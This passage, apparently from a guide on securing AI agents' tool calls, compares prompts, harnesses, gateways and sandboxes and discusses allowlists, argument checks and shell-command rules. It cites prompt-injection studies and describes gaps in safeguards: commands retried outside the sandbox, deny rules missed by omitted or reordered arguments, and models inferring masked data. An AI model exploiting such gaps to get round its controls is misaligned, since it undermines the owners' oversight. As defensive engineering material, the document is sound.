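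The prompt rules made the models reveal less in their answers but barely changed what the models received or did. A model that decides not to repeat a secret already has it in its context, where it can influence later calls. A second model that reviewed each answer had the same weakness. When this reviewer replaced the gateway, 58.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trials still failed.

The fall in fulfilled tasks from 79.1% to 60.9% is partly intentional. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy was meant to deny or hold, and none of these counted as fulfilled with the gateway. The agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks whose requests or replies the gateway altered, and 90.0% of the five that it let through unchanged. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often such a gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

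A completion is safe and useful if the agent did the permitted work without a security failure and without revealing a protected fact by paraphrasing it. With each scenario group weighted equally, the gateway raised the rate of safe and useful completion by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2) and lowered the rate of security failures by 41.2 points (27.7 to 54.9). On a subset of 20 tasks, another model played an attacker who rephrased the request after each refusal. The attacker caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs without the gateway and 0.9% with it.

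The researchers also added the gateway's functions one at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only controls on calls and whole records, 46.7% of trials were free of failures. Removing forbidden fields raised the share to 69.4%, masking whole values and restricting writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in text raised it to 100%. A gateway that also edits replies therefore protects data much better than one that only allows or denies calls.

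Some information still leaked, because the gateway can remove a value from a reply but cannot stop the model from drawing conclusions from the rest. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gateway, the answer contained an exact email address that had never reached the model. The model had worked it out from the person's name and the company's usual email format. In another trial, the agent inferred facts about a hidden field from the number of records its searches returned.

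The product's developers produced these results and also assembled the tasks, policies and simulated services. Language models judged whether the work was useful, and no human checked their verdicts. A fault in the simulated services affected 116 of the main trials, but excluding them changed the reduction in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. The study did not test live services, completed human approvals or limits that apply across several calls. The study is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but weaker evidence of how much a business would gain from it.

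### The operating system

The operating system can run a program in a sandbox, which limits what the program and any other programs it starts can do. A harness instead checks a command before it runs, mainly by its text. The UT Austin course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask for approval, and Codex has a separate setting for each.

By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost every file on the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks them. It can't connect to the network directly, so its traffic must go through a proxy that checks the destination's name against a list of permitted domains, which is empty at first.

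These operating-system limits apply to files, programs and destinations, not to business concepts such as orders or customers. If the payment service is on the list, a script can use it to fetch a receipt or issue a refund, and the sandbox treats both connections the same way. The proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default. Anthropic has an experimental setting that decrypts it, but the setting doesn't add content filtering.

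The sandbox also applies to shell commands but not to Claude Code's own file tools, its hooks or any MCP servers on the computer. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. To isolate all these parts from the rest of the computer, Anthropic advises running the whole of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

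A limit enforced by the operating system isn't necessarily harder to change than one enforced elsewhere. Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody turns it on. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, and it does so without asking anyone if an allow rule matches the command. Administrators can close each of these gaps. But the University of Vermont points out that users can loosen the sandbox's read limits, whereas they cannot override a deny rule in managed settings. Administrators have to set a separate lock to stop users from loosening those limits.

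### Two harms from one permitted command

Fewer actions can bypass lower layers, but this makes them safer only in some cases. For example, suppose the shop's return-label script also refunds return postage, so the sandbox lets it connect to the gateway in front of the payment service. A harness rule allows the agent to run the script.

If an error in the script makes it request a €900 refund on the €38.50 teapot order, the harness receives only the script's name, and the sandbox detects only a permitted connection. Of the four places, only the gateway has enough information to catch the error. It receives the order number and the amount, so it can compare them with the payment record and refuse the refund.

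Another error makes the script delete the folder of case notes. The deletion involves no further tool call or network traffic, so neither the harness nor the gateway has anything to check. A sandbox that lets the script write only to the folder for labels prevents the deletion without any information about what the notes contain or why they matter.

A rule therefore belongs where the information needed to check it is available and the action cannot bypass the check. The table compares the four places on these two criteria.

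| Place | Information available | Missing information | Who can change the rules | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The whole conversation | What a running program does | The developer, though any text the model reads can influence it | Any call the model makes against its instructions |
| Harness | Tool names, arguments and results | What a running program does | Users and administrators, and sometimes plugins | Some hosted and built-in tools, and actions inside a running program |
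| Gateway | Requests to services, and their replies | Local files and programs, and the agent's final answer | The data's owner, with developers able only to narrow them | Local actions, and direct connections to a service |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network destinations | The business meaning of a request | Users and administrators | Anything that runs outside the sandbox |

The layers can also close each other's gaps. The gateway's refund limit fails if the script can find the payment password on the computer and contact the payment service directly. The sandbox can prevent this by allowing connections only to the gateway, and the password can be kept on the gateway, where the script can't read it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such an arrangement for git, a program for storing and sharing code. The git program inside the sandbox has only a limited credential.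 A proxy outside the sandbox verifies that credential, checks, for instance, that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real credential. If the shop handles payments in the same way, the owner can change the label script without rechecking each time that it respects the refund limit.

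## Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist names the calls a gate permits, and the gate refuses all other calls or refers them to a person. A denylist names the calls a gate forbids, and the gate permits all other calls or refers them to a person. The difference matters most for calls that nobody anticipated. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a denylist as a purely negative specification, which protects only against the calls its writers thought to list.

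A list labeled an allowlist may not work as one. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, which documents the data company's coding agent, describes a "network domain allowlist" that permits every domain when empty, whereas a true allowlist would permit none. In the code editor Cursor, an empty allowlist makes the agent ask every time, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

### How gates combine the lists

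Let $C$ be the set of all calls an agent can make, $A$ the set of calls that match an allow rule, and $D$ the set of calls that match a deny rule. The set $A \setminus D$ contains the calls that match an allow rule but no deny rule.

| Gate | Permits | Refuses | Refers to a person or a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist only | $A$ | all other calls | none |
| Denylist only | $C \setminus D$ | $D$ | none |
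| Allowlist with exceptions | $A \setminus D$ | all other calls | none |
| Three lists | $A \setminus D$ | $D$ | all other calls |

A missing deny rule does far more damage when the denylist is the only barrier. If the shop's owner forgets her rule against refunds on flagged orders, the agent can refund up to €100 on such an order, but the allowlist still blocks everything else. If she permits every call and lists only the forbidden ones, forgetting a rule can let the agent do anything the tools can do, such as issue a €5,000 refund.

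Allowlists and denylists can look alike in a settings file. Anthropic describes a setup for Claude Code in which the user allows all shell commands and adds a hook that rejects a few. This setup contains an allow rule but works as a denylist, because only the commands the hook rejects are blocked.

Most coding agents use three lists. The gate refuses calls on the denylist, runs calls on the allowlist and asks about the rest, with the denylist taking precedence. For the agent's first week, the shop's owner might let it look things up, forbid refunds and decide everything else herself. If the tools run on an MCP server named `shop`, her Claude Code settings would be:

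```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["mcp__shop__query_orders", "mcp__shop__read_file"],
    "deny": ["mcp__shop__issue_refund"]
  }
}
```

The other three tools, `send_email`, `write_file` and `run_command`, are on neither list, so in Claude Code's manual mode the owner has to approve each call to them.

The strictness of a three-list gate depends on who or what answers its approval requests. Chen and Lin argue that people approve so many requests that the "ask" category largely becomes a second allowlist, leaving the denylist to provide most of the protection. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode, so a classifier answers most of the requests. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that unattended sessions, which have nobody to ask, start in manual mode by default and deny any call that needs approval, unless a rule, a hook or the developer's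 own code approves it. Another mode, `dontAsk`, denies every call that would otherwise prompt a request. This is close to default deny, although it still permits some actions that no rule mentions, such as reading files in the working folder.

### The argument for default deny

Saltzer and Schroeder called default deny "fail-safe defaults" and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They reasoned that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, so denying access to those objects is the safer default. In their view, a designer should have to justify allowing a program to use something, rather than justify denying it. Levchenko (2017) reprints their explanation in *Principles* for a university security course.

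In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Ranum (2005) criticized the opposite habit in company networks. His list starts with "Default Permit", followed by "Enumerating Badness", which means listing all known threats in order to block them.

Applied to tool calls, the argument has four premises:

1. Harmful calls are open-ended, so nobody can list them all.
2. The calls that a job needs are easier to list.
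3. A gap in an allowlist causes a refusal, while a gap in a denylist lets the harm happen.
4. People notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful permissions, and refusals cost less.

If all four are true, a gate should refuse any call that nobody has listed. Each of them is open to a serious objection.

### Are harmful calls open-ended?

Ranum recalled a time when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network, and a security team could study and block each one. By 2005, industry analysts were counting 200 to 700 new threats a month. Agents' denylists have the same trouble keeping up. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 real denylists and found that 69.0% to 98.6% of those meant to block a given kind of file operation left some way to perform it, depending on the operation.

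One could object that there are only a few harms to prevent, however many ways there are to cause them. The shop's owner mainly fears wrong refunds, leaked customer data and lost files. If the gate could recognise these outcomes, three prohibitions might be enough.

A rule for shell commands matches the command's text, but the command's effect is certain only when it runs. A rule can cover every case, however, when the form of a call determines its effect. For example, a shop's gateway can block all refunds on flagged orders with one rule, but no comparable rule can block every misleading email.

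### Are needed calls easier to list?

Ranum compared the 30 or so legitimate programs on his own computer with the more than 75,000 viruses that a typical antivirus product recognised. He argued that it would be simpler to track the 30 programs and let nothing else run. He also persuaded an online banking client to accept only web requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reported that the site held up well, but gave no measurements.

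He expected executives to reply that their networks were too complicated for such a list. He answered that a technology chief who doesn't know roughly what the network is doing can't plan its capacity or security either.

That answer works less well for coding agents. A programmer may ask for something new every hour, and the agent composes new commands for each request, so an allowlist that covers one day's work may block commands needed the next day. Ranum's count of 30 programs doesn't help here, since a single program may be able to do thousands of different things.

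Part of the difficulty is that people guess at an agent's needs instead of testing them. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that examines the permissions a code repository's rules request for an agent. It compares the same coding task with and without a permission, and checks the resulting program rather than trusting the agent's claim that it has finished. If the task still succeeds without the permission, the tool reports the rule as suspicious. This test can identify unnecessary permissions to remove from a list, but it cannot predict which permissions future tasks will need.

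A gate can also sandbox an unlisted command or send it for review, instead of refusing it or letting it run freely. In Cursor's recommended mode, allowlisted calls run at once, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews calls that don't use the sandbox. This keeps the caution of default deny without requiring anyone to foresee every command, but it is less predictable than fixed rules.

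Some products let the user choose between an allowlist and a denylist. Seqera's *Command approval* describes an assistant for scientific computing with one mode that automatically runs only safe, read-only commands and another that runs everything except dangerous ones. It recommends the first for "maximum security" and the second for "experienced users". An experienced user may notice damage sooner, but the second mode still runs any dangerous command missing from its list.

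The premise holds for the shop, which has only a few recurring jobs. The owner can draw up most of the allowlist from a month of ordinary tool calls.

### Does a gap in an allowlist cost only a refusal?

If the owner forgets to put `write_file` on an allowlist, the agent cannot save its notes until she adds the tool. If she uses a denylist and forgets to forbid a dangerous call, the call runs. This is the main argument for allowlists, but it covers only omissions from the list, and an allowlist can also cause harm through the tools it permits.

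Suppose the owner allows `run_command` without conditions because the agent needs the return-label script. Her allowlist is short, but that entry also permits a command that deletes the case notes. General-purpose programs create the same problem when a rule allows them without limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a single `*` on Codex's list of allowed domains admits every public host that no rule denies. With that entry, the allowlist works as a denylist. In 2025, Cursor's *Agent security* described the editor's command allowlist as a best-effort feature and not a security control.

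Claude Code's auto mode ignores allow rules that are too broad, but it needs a denylist of such rules to recognise them. Anthropic concedes that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete".

Default deny still blocks every call that no entry matches, so the objection doesn't favour denylists, but it does make the length of an allowlist a poor guide to its safety. The owner has to judge each entry by the most harmful call it would allow, and replace `run_command` with something that runs only the label script.

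The software that reads the rules can also be stricter about allow rules than deny rules, because an overly broad allow rule can be dangerous, while an overly broad deny rule is a nuisance. Claude Code accepts a deny rule that uses `*` to cover every tool, but ignores an allow rule that does so. An allow rule may use the wildcard only for the tools of one named server. Deny rules that come with a downloaded project take effect immediately, while its allow rules take effect only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

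### Are refusals visible and cheap?

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which people quickly detect, while a mistake in one that denies access tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

They were writing about people who complain when a computer turns them away. When an agent's tool call is refused, the refusal goes first to the model. The shop's agent might apologise to the customer and close the case, and the owner would never learn that a rule was missing. People see refusals only if the harness shows them. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, for example, the user gets a notification and can find the action in a list of recent blocks.

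Some refusals also do more harm than others. Anthropic estimates that a wrongful block by its classifier sets the agent back by a single retry, because the agent usually finds another way. That estimate fits tasks that can be done in several acceptable ways, but if the shop's allowlist lacks the only tool that can issue refunds, no retry will help. A refusal halfway through a job can be worse, for instance if the agent has cancelled a customer's order and then cannot create the replacement.

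At one level of *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment agents, the policy denied all 9,385 transfer calls that models made in 4,960 runs. That is nearly two calls per run, so the models often tried again after a refusal. Trying again didn't help, because a fixed rule can't be worn down as a person can. But all the requests in the test came from attacks, so it can't show how often an allowlist would block legitimate payments. Anyone considering an allowlist would need to measure that rate for their own agent.

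The most serious objection to allowlists is that frequent refusals lead people to widen them. Anthropic reports that many users set up blanket allow rules for convenience. People notice a wrongful refusal immediately but an unnecessary permission only when it causes harm, so they have more reason to add permissions than to remove them. Saved approvals can also add to the list without anyone reviewing it as a whole.

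Even so, a widened allowlist is usually no worse than a denylist, which permits every unlisted call from the first day. It can be worse if people get so frustrated that they switch the gate off, which Claude Code's users can do with a single option. Strict default deny therefore suits the shop, where wrongful refusals should become rare after a few weeks, better than it suits a general coding agent, which keeps needing new kinds of calls. Sending the coding agent's unlisted calls to a classifier or a sandbox may protect more in practice, because people are more likely to leave that on.

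### Three hard cases

The default applies only to calls that no rule matches, so its benefit depends on how the rules identify a call. Suppose all the shop's tools come from one server. The owner could allow each tool by name and cap refunds at €100. She could instead allow everything on the server with one wildcard, or use only a denylist that blocks refunds above €100.

| Case | Named tools, with conditions | Wildcard for the server | Denylist only |
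|---|---|---|---|
| The server adds a tool | refuses | permits | permits |
| `send_email` changes its behaviour | permits | permits | permits |
| A refund call omits the amount | refuses | permits | permits |

If the payment company adds a tool that changes the shop's bank details, only the list of named tools blocks it. The wildcard allows it, even though the owner has never heard of it. If the company renames a tool, an allow rule for the old name stops working and the agent reports the problem, but a deny rule stops working silently. Claude Code warns at startup about deny rules that match no known tool, but it skips this check for names containing an underscore, including those of all MCP tools.

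**New behaviour under an old name.** Suppose an update makes `send_email` copy each message to a marketing company. The call looks the same, so neither an allowlist nor a denylist detects the change. The harness could store each tool's description and arguments when the owner approves it, and ask her again if either changes. This would reveal a new "copy to" argument but not new code behind an unchanged description, and the shop cannot inspect code that runs on another company's server.

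A deny rule that checks an argument can miss calls that omit it. Suppose the payment service treats a refund request without an amount as a full refund. A rule that denies amounts above €100 has no amount to compare, so the call goes through and might refund €900. A rule that allows amounts up to €100 doesn't match either, but default deny then refuses the call. Claude Code has the same gap. The deny rule `Agent(model:*)` blocks every request for a helper agent that names a model, but not one that omits it. Anthropic doesn't let allow rules match a single argument, since one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe.

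### When a denylist is still worth having

Deny rules are useful for making exceptions to an allowlist, as with the flagged orders. They also set firm limits for an agent whose unlisted calls go to a person or a classifier. A user of Claude Code's auto mode can tell the agent not to publish any code, and the classifier will treat this as a prohibition. But the prohibition can be lost if a long session drops old messages. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee, because deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. The guarantee covers only calls that match the rule. Anthropic notes that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

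A denylist with gaps can still prevent honest mistakes. An agent that isn't trying to evade the denylist will mostly use the common form of a command, and the refusal can suggest a better command. OpenAI advises including a recommended alternative in a "forbidden" rule for Codex where appropriate, such as a different search program. The shop's owner could likewise forbid an outdated label script and name its replacement in the refusal message.

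Denylist entries are also quick to add. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a commentary on Ranum's essay from the programming blog Coding Horror, accepts denylists "in helper roles for spot fixes" but rejects them as the main defence. If the owner learns that refunds on gift cards go to the wrong account, she can deny them within a minute and repair the tool the next day. Meanwhile, her allowlist still limits what else the agent can do.

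## Checking the arguments of a tool call

If a rule lets the shop's agent use `issue_refund` without checking the arguments, the agent can refund €5 or €5,000, on the right order or a stranger's. These calls differ only in their arguments, so Shi and colleagues write rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. In their to-do list example, the agent may send a Slack message only to the user's own account.

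The owner can't assume that the tool will check its own arguments. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the airline's policy document warns twice that the booking system doesn't enforce the cancellation rules. Some payment services reject refunds larger than the original payment, but the owner would have to test whether hers does.

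### Five checks on one refund

Suppose a customer paid €50 for a teapot (€38.50) and a cup (€11.50), and the model proposes a refund of €80 because the parcel arrived damaged. The shop can check the call in five ways, each needing more information than the one before.

| Check | What it needs | A refund it stops | A refund it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and shape | The names and types of the arguments | An amount written as "eighty" | €5,000 |
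| Bounds | Fixed limits for each argument | €5,000 | €80 for a late parcel |
| Consistency between fields | The whole call | €80 for a late parcel, if the shop pays at most €10 for lateness | €80 for damage to a €50 order |
| Trusted records | Current order and payment data | €80 for damage to a €50 order | €45, a figure that only the customer's email mentions |
| Source of the value | A log of where each value came from | €45, a figure that only the customer's email mentions | A wrong price in the shop's own records |

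The usual way to write the checks on shape and bounds is JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what a piece of structured data may contain:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{5}$"},
    "amount_eur": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 100},
    "reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "late", "returned"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_eur", "reason"],
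  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last two entries make every argument required and reject any argument that isn't on the list. The lower limit rules out negative refunds, which the owner's earlier Cedar rule allowed. The €80 refund passes because 80 is a number between 0 and 100. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tool calls, runs checks of this kind and returns an error that identifies the broken constraint, so the model can correct the call.

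JSON Schema can express some rules about combinations of arguments, such as "if the reason is `late`, the amount is at most 10". The standard can't compare two arguments, so a rule such as "the start date comes before the end date" needs ordinary code or a policy language. A consistency check also compares the call's arguments only with each other. If the tool had an extra argument for the order total, the model could write 80 for both the amount and the total, and the call would pass the check even if the real total was different.

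The record check finally stops the €80 refund. Let $a$ be the proposed amount, $p$ what the customer paid and $r$ what the shop has already refunded on the order. The gate allows the refund only if

$a \le p - r$

Here $p = 50$ and $r = 0$, so the €80 refund fails. Once the shop has refunded the teapot, $r$ is 38.50 and the shop can refund at most €11.50 more. The gate must also confirm that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate with such an ownership check in *LEANGUARD* and tested it on τ²-bench. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped, only 551 were malformed, and 268 concerned something the customer didn't own.

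Records can change between the check and the payment. If the model proposes the same refund twice within a second, both checks may read $r = 0$. LEANGUARD prevents this by recording a permitted call before the tool runs. If the tool never returns a response, the entry stays, so the agent can't repeat an operation that may already have happened.

The source check covers values that are possible but that nobody with authority chose. Suppose the customer writes that one of the shop's staff promised a €45 refund. That is less than €50, so the call passes the record check. A source check would accept an amount only if it matched the price of the damaged items or came from the owner, so it would send this call to her. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a similar rule for bank payments, which may go only to accounts that the user named or has paid before. Its gate takes facts from tool results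 and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 0%, while success on 16 ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

In those banking tasks, the user owns the account and can be trusted. The shop's customers are strangers, and their emails are reasonable evidence of which item broke but poor evidence of what the shop owes them. The shop's owner therefore has to decide which sources to trust for each argument.

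A gate could also correct a bad value instead of refusing the call. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search for a similar call that the policy permits. On 252 recorded refusals caused by argument values, it found a permitted alternative for 88, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. Cutting an €80 refund to a €50 limit would be riskier, because the wrong amount may mean that the model has confused two orders. If the gate refuses the call and gives the limit in an error message, the model can look up the order again.

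### Valid form and acceptable content

Model providers can guarantee the form of a call with a technique called constrained output. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode in which the model generates its arguments piece by piece, and at each step the software permits only pieces that fit the schema. The amount is then always a number and the tool always exists. Validation is a separate step, in which a program examines the finished call and decides whether to accept it. Constrained output would let the €80 refund through, because its form is correct.

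Constrained output may not enforce the whole schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that most of the company's helper libraries remove limits such as `minimum` and `maximum` before sending a schema to the model, and add them to the field's description instead. Some helpers then check the answer against the original schema, but at least one doesn't. AWS also lists limits on numbers and text length as unsupported. The €100 limit in the shop's schema may reach the model only as a hint, so the owner needs a validator in the harness or gateway to enforce it.

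A harness can make constrained output more useful by writing a new schema for each situation. In an experiment in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), the schema listed every identifier and action allowed for the current decision. The shop's harness could likewise list only the orders of the customer who wrote, which would prevent the model from naming another customer's order. This moves part of the record check into the schema, but the list won't reflect any changes made after the harness created it.

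Many developers don't enforce constraints in code even where it would be easy. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 5,017 constraints that agent programs place on their calls to language models. Code can always check whether an answer has the right form, but 13% of the constraints on form appeared only in a prompt.

### Arguments the model leaves out

A schema, like a deny rule on large refunds, can let through a call that omits the amount. In JSON Schema, `maximum` applies only if the field is present, so the shop's schema would accept such a call if `amount_eur` were not in the `required` list. Strict mode wouldn't prevent this, because it lets the model omit optional fields.

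Yu and colleagues distinguish writing a rule as a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true, from writing it as a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition is true. If a value used in the condition is missing, a prohibition usually lets the call through, while a precondition stops it.

In tests on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one prohibition checked an argument that the tool didn't have, so it never took effect. The researchers' software replaced it with a broader rule that checked an argument the tool did have. Successful attacks that used a tool call fell from 15 of 105 to none, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. A rule that has never blocked anything may therefore be broken, and repairing it can make the agent fail ordinary tasks that it used to complete.

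The simplest remedy is to require every argument that a rule tests. If an argument has to stay optional, the harness can fill in the default before the check and send the completed call to the tool, so that the rule and the tool use the same value. The harness should also convert values to one standard form before the check. Claude Code's deny rules for single arguments compare the value exactly as the model wrote it, and Anthropic notes that a rule against the short model name `opus` doesn't match the model's full name.

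### Free text and pattern scanning

Patterns work for text with a recognisable form, such as a card number or a web address. They work least well when the harm depends on what the text means. The owner could block every email that contains the word "Friday", but this would stop harmless messages and miss an email that says "by the end of the week". *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) criticises the keyword lists in existing gates because a paraphrase gets past them.

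Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built an interception layer that relies heavily on patterns. It pauses each tool call and sends it through three stages:

1. It extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it marks the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks, attempts to reach sensitive files, prompt injection and leaks of personal data.
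3. It checks the call against the operator's own policies, written in JSON Schema.

AEGIS then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person, who has five minutes to decide. It signs each decision and links it to the previous one, so that later changes to the log are detectable. AEGIS works with 14 agent frameworks.

In tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries containing the word "or", which made them resemble an attack. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 95% of calls it was at most 14.7 milliseconds. This is negligible compared with the seconds a model may take to answer.

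The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears because Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks from known techniques, which the patterns describe. They acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. AEGIS also can't check calls made outside the software it monitors. For the shop, the larger gap is that an €80 refund contains no suspicious text for the patterns to match. A JSON Schema policy could cap the amount, but it couldn't look up what the customer paid.

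A language model can read free text that pattern matching can't handle. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a model extracts values, such as the recipients, from an agent's output, and generated code then applies the rule. The rule is fixed, but the decision depends on what the model extracts, so the gate as a whole is not deterministic.

Removing the free text is often better. The shop's schema does this for `reason`, which was a sentence and is now one of three codes. The body of an email can't be reduced to a code, and the agent's answers in a chat may not pass through a tool. LEANGUARD checks only tool calls. In its customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's written answer still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without LEANGUARD.

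### Turning a written policy into checks

A shop owner can write a few conditions by hand, but a large company may have a long rulebook. Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to turn such documents into checks for each tool. In an example from *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a function that takes the order, the payment source and the refund target as inputs and runs just before the tool that cancels an order.

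*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, IBM's method. A model sorts the policy into statements about each tool and writes examples of calls that obey or break them. It then turns the examples into tests and rewrites the checking code until the code passes or the attempts run out. On 61 separate handwritten tests for an airline's tools, the best code passed 82% on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had. For the worst tool, it passed 54%. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* now offers ToolGuard as a ready-made component for building agents.

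Newer models may do better. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model wrote 16 deny rules for an airline in a single attempt, and the rules gave the right result in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The tests were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Even a good draft can contain rules that stop the agent from doing its job. Yu and colleagues had a model draft 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy and found structural defects in 29. In a similar exercise with a retail policy, "authenticate the user" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that authenticate customers. A program can find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but it can't detect a rule that reverses the policy's meaning. For example, a telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue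 before requesting payment, and the resulting rule forbade requests for overdue bills. The researchers found this error by running the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks that had succeeded.

Some requirements can't be checked from a call's arguments alone. Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in an airline policy and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results. For example, a booking call has the same arguments whether or not the customer has agreed to the price. Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among the inputs to their checks, but the ToolGuard code that Kang and colleagues tested didn't receive it. That code blocked many legitimate bookings and changes.

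### Scoped wrappers

The owner can avoid some checks by giving the agent a narrower tool. A scoped wrapper exposes one safe use of a broader tool and fixes the other arguments. `send_email` takes a recipient, a subject and a body, and each can go wrong. A wrapper for receipts needs only an order number:

```python
def send_receipt(order_id):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    send_email(
        to=order.customer_email,
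        subject=f"Receipt for order {order_id}",
        body=receipt_text(order),
    )
```

The model can no longer choose the address or the words. If it picks the wrong order, another customer gets a copy of their own receipt, which is a nuisance but doesn't reveal anyone's data to someone else. The shop still needs a limit on how many receipts the agent sends.

A wrapper restricts an agent only if the agent can't call the broader tool directly. In Claude Code, users can limit the web-fetching tool to certain sites. Anthropic recommends this over patterns that try to restrict a general download command, but warns that the limit doesn't hold if the agent can still run such commands. Likewise, the shop must remove the agent's direct access to `send_email` and let only the wrapper call it.

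Restricting arguments makes an agent less flexible. For example, an agent that can send only receipts can't tell a customer whether a lid fits an older teapot. Sankar and colleagues tested a stricter limit, under which agents could read the customer's records and public data but change nothing. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. On the telecom tasks, which rarely required a change, the ordinary success rate stayed at about 75%. A restriction therefore interferes less with ordinary tasks when the agent seldom needs the actions it blocks.

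For the shop, a good compromise is a wrapper called `reply_to_customer`, which takes a case number and a body. It fixes the recipient and the subject but lets the agent answer any question. The body still needs whatever checks the owner can devise, so separate wrappers for receipts and return labels are worth having if the agent sends many of them, though somebody has to test and maintain each wrapper.

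The owner has the same choice with refunds. A tool called `refund_item` could take an order number and an item, and look up the price itself. The model then couldn't request an €80 refund on a €50 order, but it also couldn't refund €5 for a small chip. If such partial refunds are rare, the owner can handle them herself. If they are common, she should keep the amount as an argument and rely on the record check.

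## Rules for shell commands

The shop's agent needs `run_command` only to make return labels. The tool's only argument is a line of text, which the harness passes to a shell, a program that reads commands and starts other programs. This argument is the hardest in the shop to check because a shell command is itself a small program, and the shell rewrites it before anything runs. A refund amount, by contrast, reaches the payment service just as the model proposed it. A shell command can also do more damage. GitHub warns users of its command-line agent that a shell command can do anything their own account can do, such as deleting files or making network requests.

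### From text to running program

Suppose the agent wants to collect its case notes in one file and writes `cat notes/*.txt > all.txt`. GNU's *Shell Operation* describes what Bash, a widely used shell, does with such a line:

1. It breaks the text into words and operators. Here `>` is an operator.
2. It parses the words and operators into commands. This line contains only one.
3. It expands the words, replacing `notes/*.txt` with the names of all the files that fit, such as `notes/0192.txt` and `notes/0193.txt`.
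4. It carries out redirections. It opens `all.txt` for the output and removes `> all.txt` from the command.
5. It runs `cat` with the file names as arguments.

A gate checks the text before the first step, when the shell has not yet looked up the file names. Expansion can also require running another command, because the shell can insert one command's output into the text of another. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) presents a mathematical model of the standard shell language, in which expansion is a four-stage process that can run commands, which in turn triggers more expansion. The Open Group (2024), which publishes the standard, also requires a shell to run each complete command before parsing the next, so the first line of a script can change the files or variables that determine what the second line does.

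Agents often use these features. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on simulated office work. Depending on the set-up, 88% to 97% of the models' shell calls combined several commands or used features such as loops and redirection. A gate that could parse only single, plain commands would have to refuse those calls or refer them for review.

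### How Codex matches commands

A Codex rule contains a list of words, called a prefix, and a decision. If the label script is called `make-label`, the shop's owner could write:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["make-label"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["ls"], decision = "allow")
```

Codex compares the prefix with the start of the command, word by word, and accepts anything after it. The first rule therefore covers `make-label` with any order number. The second covers `ls`, which lists the files in a folder.

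The order of words in a command affects whether a rule matches. In an example from OpenAI, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. If the rule was meant to allow the command, the user is at most asked an unnecessary question, but if it was meant to forbid the command, it fails to block it.

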